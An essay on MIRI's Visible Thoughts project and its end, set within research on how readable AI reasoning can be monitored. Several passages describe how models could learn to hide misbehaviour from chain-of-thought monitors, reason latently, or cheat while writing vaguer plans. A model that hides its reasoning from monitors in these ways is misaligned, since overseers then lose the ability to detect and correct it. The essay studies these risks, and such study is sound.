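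*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) is a prominent statement of the concern, and its subtitle calls monitorability a "new and fragile" opportunity. Evan Hubinger, whose survey of alignment plans had helped motivate MIRI's project, was a co-author. The paper argues that a model often has to write out its steps on a hard enough problem because the text serves as its working memory, so an observer can read at least some of the reasoning the model needs.

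*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways in which monitoring a model's reasoning could fail. Developers might penalise a model whenever a monitor finds something bad in its reasoning, which could teach it to leave such things out. They might also penalise the reasoning by accident, if it leaks into the material they grade. Even if they grade only the final answer, the same network produces the reasoning and the answer, so habits learned in one may spread to the other. The paper adds badly specified rewards, which reward something other than what the developers want. A different danger is latent reasoning, which happens in the network's internal numbers and never becomes text.

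The reasoning of OpenAI's o3 already contained odd repeated phrases, such as "disclaim disclaim illusions". A researcher who had studied it thought that safety training had caused much of the increase in these phrases. Before that training, the reasoning looked much less degenerate, though still not as tidy as a chatbot's answers. The same researcher expected words to drift from their ordinary meanings by default. That would be harder to deal with than compression, because readers can see that words are missing but may not notice that a familiar word has changed its meaning.

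By late 2026, OpenAI had reported that its model Astra did worse than earlier models on its standard monitorability tests, meaning that when Astra misbehaved, its chain of thought contained less evidence of the misbehavior. *Astra is hard to monitor*, which quotes this finding, predicts that monitoring will probably never be easier than it is now.

Better models also need to write out less of their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. If so, developers can't preserve readable reasoning just by being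 careful in later stages of training.

As models grew more capable, MIRI's stories might have given them more reason than mathematics to keep using written thoughts. The answer to a sum follows from the question, so a strong enough model can skip the working. In the ferryman's story, the author made up the soldiers who crossed the river an hour ago, and nothing earlier in the story implies them. Even a very strong model would therefore predict the excuse better with the thought than without it, so training on such stories would keep rewarding the use of thoughts. This would last only while the model was learning to imitate authors. If developers later rewarded it for stories that players enjoyed, it could learn to invent the soldiers without writing them down.

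## Why pessimists about alignment paid for the experiment

In MIRI's announcement, Soares wrote that no plan he knew of for an excellent future, including alignment plans that depend on readable thoughts, had "much hope worth speaking of". Yet he and Yudkowsky wanted to "rush ahead" and find out how much of current models' thinking could happen in writing.

People can expect a plan to fail and still want to know whether one part of it works. But that doesn't fully explain why Soares and Yudkowsky, who thought time was short, would spend it and over a million dollars on a part of other people's plans. Much of the reason is that they were also using the prizes to look for someone who could run projects for them.

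### How bad they thought things were

In early September 2021, Yudkowsky took questions from invited guests, most of them anonymous, in an online chat. MIRI published the transcript, *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, on 11 November, less than three weeks before it announced the project. The transcript opens with a passage by Soares, who put the odds of AGI (artificial general intelligence) by 2070 at around 85% and thought some group might be on the brink of it within two years.

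When a guest asked Yudkowsky how he would reassign alignment researchers if he could give them orders, he first said he didn't know. He thought the situation looked "incredibly grim" and that hard work alone wouldn't fix it. He expected other groups to build AGI within three months to two years of the first group, and one of them to eventually run it carelessly. The first group would therefore need an AI powerful enough to stop the others and safe enough to trust, which he thought was too hard to build in the time available.

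Yudkowsky's main reason was that developers can only train an AI safely while it is too weak to do serious harm. Suppose they penalise a weak AI whenever people catch it manipulating someone, and then make it far more capable. He expected the AI's general skill at planning and predicting people to carry over, but not the restriction. He compared this to teaching a young AI that 2 + 2 = 5 in a few special contexts. As it got better at arithmetic, it would probably work out the right answer in those contexts too. Developers couldn't correct the manipulation at that stage, because the first serious mistake might kill them.

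One guest thought this was too gloomy. The guest argued that an AI that could usefully carry out complicated requests would need more than a superficial patch, and that attentive developers would see earlier signs of anything wrong with its goals. Yudkowsky answered that a very intelligent system with bad goals would have reason to hide what it was doing. They disagreed about whether the dangerous faults appear while a system is still weak enough to correct, and no experiment on GPT-3 could have settled that.

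He was no more hopeful about looking inside the network. He called Olah exceptional for doing work that might lead to something important, but expected "far too little done far too late". He thought researchers would have an interesting picture of some pattern in layer 47 when they needed to know whether the system was plotting to kill them.

Steve Omohundro wanted developers to run only AI systems with a mathematical proof that they would stay within safe limits. Yudkowsky replied that nobody knew how to use proofs about a network's numbers to draw conclusions about its goals. He added that even if some new method produced more structured representations, they would come without comments and wouldn't match human concepts well. MIRI's authors would have supplied something like those comments, but only for stories, and with no guarantee that they described the network's own concepts.

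### Why readable thoughts might not be enough

The guests also raised the idea behind the experiment. Some alignment researchers hope for "scalable oversight", in which people supervise powerful AI systems with help from other AI systems. Yudkowsky said he had seen no plausible account of how thoughts that people can check would produce powerful outputs that they can't check but can still trust. His usual example of such an output was a design for molecular machines. Any reader of the ferryman's story can judge whether a frightened man would blame the river, but an operator might understand every sentence of the reasoning behind a molecular machine and still have no idea what the design would do.

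A guest suggested that people could check the arguments for a design rather than the design itself. Yudkowsky thought an untrustworthy superintelligence (an AI far more intelligent than people) could write persuasive arguments for false conclusions, so its operators would need some reason to trust it before reading them. The guest replied that the plan would begin by automating only tasks people already knew how to check and build up from there, rather than start with a superintelligence. Yudkowsky answered that someone would end the world with a less careful system long before this slow method caught up. He also expected errors whenever developers trained a fast model to reproduce the work of a slower process. Imitative amplification, as Hubinger's survey describes it, has to repeat this step many times.

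Yudkowsky (2022) made the case against readable thoughts more fully in *AGI ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect disaster. He posted it on 5 June 2022, six months after the announcement, so it can't show what he was thinking when he agreed to pay for the stories. But his position in it is much the same as in the September chat, and two of its arguments apply closely to the project.

The first is about what human authors can write down. "Words only trace our real thoughts," Yudkowsky wrote in the edition on MIRI's website. Most of the thinking behind a sentence never becomes words, so no dataset contains it and no model can imitate it directly. He concluded that developers probably can't train a powerful system entirely by having it imitate human text. The exception is a system intelligent enough to work out what the writers were thinking, but he didn't count that as imitation.

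MIRI's dataset also has this problem. An author can write that the ferryman is afraid of soldiers, but probably can't say where the idea of soldiers came from or why it seemed better than a flood. Even annotated stories would leave out most of the author's thinking. That may not matter as much as Yudkowsky believed. A commenter on one of his later essays pointed out that a model can copy the useful steps people write down, and that those steps can lead it to correct conclusions for the same reasons they work for people. The commenter expected this to remain an empirical question until well after AI had transformed the world. If so, that was a good reason to run experiments like MIRI's.

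The second argument is an early version of the worry that penalising a model's bad thoughts teaches it to hide them. Yudkowsky expected such training to have this effect as well as improving the thoughts. Suppose a model plans to cheat on 20 tasks out of 100, and a monitor that reads its thoughts catches 15 of them. The developers penalise the model each time, and after a while the monitor catches nothing. They can't tell from this whether the model has stopped cheating or is still cheating on all 20 tasks and describing its plans more vaguely.

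MIRI's proposed training didn't have this flaw, because it used no detector. The danger would come later, if developers began to penalise a model for readable thoughts they disliked. They could avoid it by reading the thoughts without training on them. Yudkowsky thought this would achieve little, because developers could discover that a system was planning to kill people without knowing how to build a stronger one that wasn't. They would at least have a reason to switch the system off, but he expected a less careful company to run its own version within a couple of years. His pessimism about readable thoughts therefore depends partly on his pessimism about cooperation between developers.

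### The case for trying anyway

None of this made Yudkowsky or Soares want to stop. The September chat and the announcement together suggest the following argument, though neither man set it out in this form.

1. No known plan for aligning advanced AI is likely to work.
2. If humanity survives anyway, some part of this pessimistic picture must be wrong. Yudkowsky called such a surprise a "miracle", by which he meant a mistake in his model of the world that turned out to be good news.
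3. A miracle wouldn't be enough by itself. People would still have to do a lot of work to make use of it, probably including large machine-learning projects.
4. MIRI couldn't run many such projects, because it had too few people who could lead them.
5. So it was worth paying for a project that would produce some evidence and might also find those people, even if the idea it tested was a long shot.

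Soares called the capacity to carry out projects like this one "the current limiting bottleneck on MIRI". The lack of a promising plan was a bigger problem, and he didn't claim that prizes would solve it or that the stories would save the world. But he had a few ideas with "at least a shred of hope", and he wanted an organisation that could act quickly if one of them turned out better than expected.

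Yudkowsky had said something similar in September. He had "a few stupid ideas" to investigate in machine learning, but they would take sizeable, secret projects staffed by people he could trust, and he didn't think anyone could currently run such projects. He thought people would probably need that ability to take advantage of any miracle, so he wanted to start building it right away. He didn't say what the ideas were, so the remark is evidence of the general shortage but may not be about Visible Thoughts. One guest thought the problem was easier than he made it sound, because it seemed possible to find five trustworthy people with the right skills among their contacts and to buy the computing power.

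The experiment also avoided a fault that Yudkowsky saw in most alignment research. He complained in the chat that researchers chose projects they knew would succeed, and that he could have predicted what the resulting papers found. Soares, by contrast, didn't know whether GPT-3 could use the stories at all.

The argument's weakness is that it could justify many projects. Almost any uncertain experiment that needs a good manager would produce some evidence and might find a leader. To prefer this one, MIRI must have thought that readable thoughts were a better bet than most alternatives, and it later said so. In the newsletter announcing the project's closure, MIRI (2024) said the idea had seemed "relatively promising" despite MIRI leaders' pessimism, "albeit still a longshot".

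### Prizes as a search for a leader

MIRI designed the prizes to find someone who could organise writers, as well as to buy stories. It would pay $20,000 for each of the first ten runs that Yudkowsky or people he chose judged acceptable. Another $1 million would go to anyone who showed that they could expand their process to produce 100 more, and MIRI was willing to pay before all 100 existed if it was convinced they were coming.

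The winner would pay the writers out of the $1 million prize and keep the rest. MIRI estimated the work at 20 author-years, so a winner who paid writers $50,000 a year would keep nothing, while one who paid $35,000 would keep $300,000. To earn much, the winner would have to be good at finding suitable writers, training them and keeping the work efficient.

Soares also wanted this person to understand why the idea might work and develop it with little help from Yudkowsky. He compared the search to finding a good company founder, but harder, because founders usually pursue their own ideas and this person would have to care about someone else's. MIRI offered promising applicants money for expenses, desks in Berkeley and weekly meetings, and said it would probably offer a job to anyone who did well.

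One reader on LessWrong was put off by the contest because it seemed to discourage collaboration. MIRI answered that collaboration was fine, but it didn't want everyone to join forces for the first ten runs and then disband. It meant the trial to find people or groups who could go on to produce 100 runs, and whom it might later hire again.

The replies to the announcement partly support Soares's view of the shortage. Several people offered to write, and one said they could find another 10 to 20 writers. But two volunteers said they wouldn't be much good at leading the project, and one of them mentioned a lack of management experience. Another reader suggested paying a company that specialises in collecting data from people. This might have produced the stories sooner, but the managers would have stayed with the company and MIRI would still have had nobody to run its next project.

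### The decision to go public

Soares worried about making AI more capable. He thought that training on annotated stories might help a model write stories with better plots, steadier tension and more consistent worlds, and that the method might spread to other tasks. MIRI's policy was to try such projects privately first, and only if the likely benefit to alignment outweighed the harm from faster progress.

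Yudkowsky had explained the reasoning for this kind of secrecy in the September chat. He saw the time left before AGI as a common resource that researchers use up by publishing. Keeping a result inside a company uses up little of it. A public demonstration uses up more, and releasing a paper, then the code, then the trained model uses up more at each step. Researchers also gain prestige at each step, so they have a personal incentive to share what would be safer to keep secret. He wanted companies such as DeepMind to let researchers earn promotions for discoveries they never published.

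MIRI tried to run the project privately in mid-2021, but the work went too slowly. Soares also favored going public because other people were already publishing related results and the likely gain in capability was fairly small. A public contest could also reach people MIRI had never heard of, which mattered if the aim was to find a leader.

The decision looks reasonable in hindsight. The work on scratchpads was about to appear, so MIRI could not have kept the general idea secret for long. An open competition was a little odd as a way to look for leaders of future secret projects, but working with someone on zombie stories for a year would have been a fairly safe way to decide whether to trust them with more sensitive work.

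### Two aims that got in each other's way

If MIRI mainly wanted evidence quickly, it should have begun with one of the cheaper pilots that readers suggested, such as mathematics problems or commented code, which would have taken weeks instead of years. MIRI said it might test fewer or shorter runs first, but it still built the prizes around a dataset of 100 long runs.

A small pilot would have been much less useful for finding a leader. Someone who trains a model on a few thousand long-division problems has shown that they can program, but not that they can recruit 20 writers and keep them working to the same standard. Although the dataset's size was a drawback for the experiment, it helped with the search for a leader, which probably explains why MIRI accepted a plan that looked so inefficient to machine-learning researchers.

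MIRI could have run a pilot first. If edits to the thoughts had reliably changed the output, potential leaders would have had a reason to believe in the larger project, and a failure would have spared them the work. It is also unclear how well the contest tested the skills MIRI needed. Managing fiction writers has something in common with managing a secret machine-learning project, but a person could be very good at the first and bad at the second.

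Soares's warning about supporters of readable-thought plans suggests that the evidence might not have changed many minds about alignment either. Those supporters could reasonably have blamed a failure on GPT-3 or said that their plans worked differently. If the experiment had succeeded, Yudkowsky could just as reasonably have said that his objections were about systems far more intelligent than GPT-3. Soares expected MIRI to learn something even if the supporters didn't. That is a good enough reason for a modest experiment, but for a million-dollar one, MIRI would have done better to agree beforehand with at least one supporter on a result that would change that supporter's mind.

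### How the project ended

In March 2023, fourteen months after accepting the 266-step partial run, MIRI withdrew the $20,000 prizes and offered $10 a step for new runs. The million-dollar prize would have paid the same rate for 100 runs of 1,000 steps, but MIRI now paid the writers directly and had to manage them itself.

By then MIRI had a regular hiring process for writers, described in its guide. Applicants received $100 for a sample of six to eight steps and an outline of the rest of the story. If the reviewers liked the sample, the applicant received $50 for five more steps, along with detailed comments, and successful writers then got a contract. This was a sensible way to find good writers, but it took up the time of MIRI's own reviewers, whom the guide describes as "pretty busy". MIRI had hoped to find someone to take over that work.

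MIRI stopped recruiting writers on 12 October 2023 and announced in its May 2024 newsletter that it was shutting the project down. The announcement page gives the closure date as 31 May 2024. The guide for authors gives 31 May 2023, but this is almost certainly a typo, because the same page puts the end of recruitment more than four months later.

MIRI wrote in the newsletter that it had hoped for a new kind of dataset and for someone who could build an organisation to produce it. "Neither hope played out," it concluded, and machine learning had moved on, so stories that would have been useful in 2022 were not necessarily useful more than two years later. MIRI thanked the many writers and support staff but did not say how many runs they had finished.

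MIRI's own priorities had also changed in 2023, when it turned towards policy and public communication to seek an international agreement to halt progress towards AI more intelligent than people. It still did some technical research, but had less use for someone who could run large machine-learning projects. Soares had written in 2021 that even a failed search might teach MIRI better ways to find leaders. The newsletter gives no sign that it did, and describes many of MIRI's ambitions as still limited by a lack of people to carry them out.
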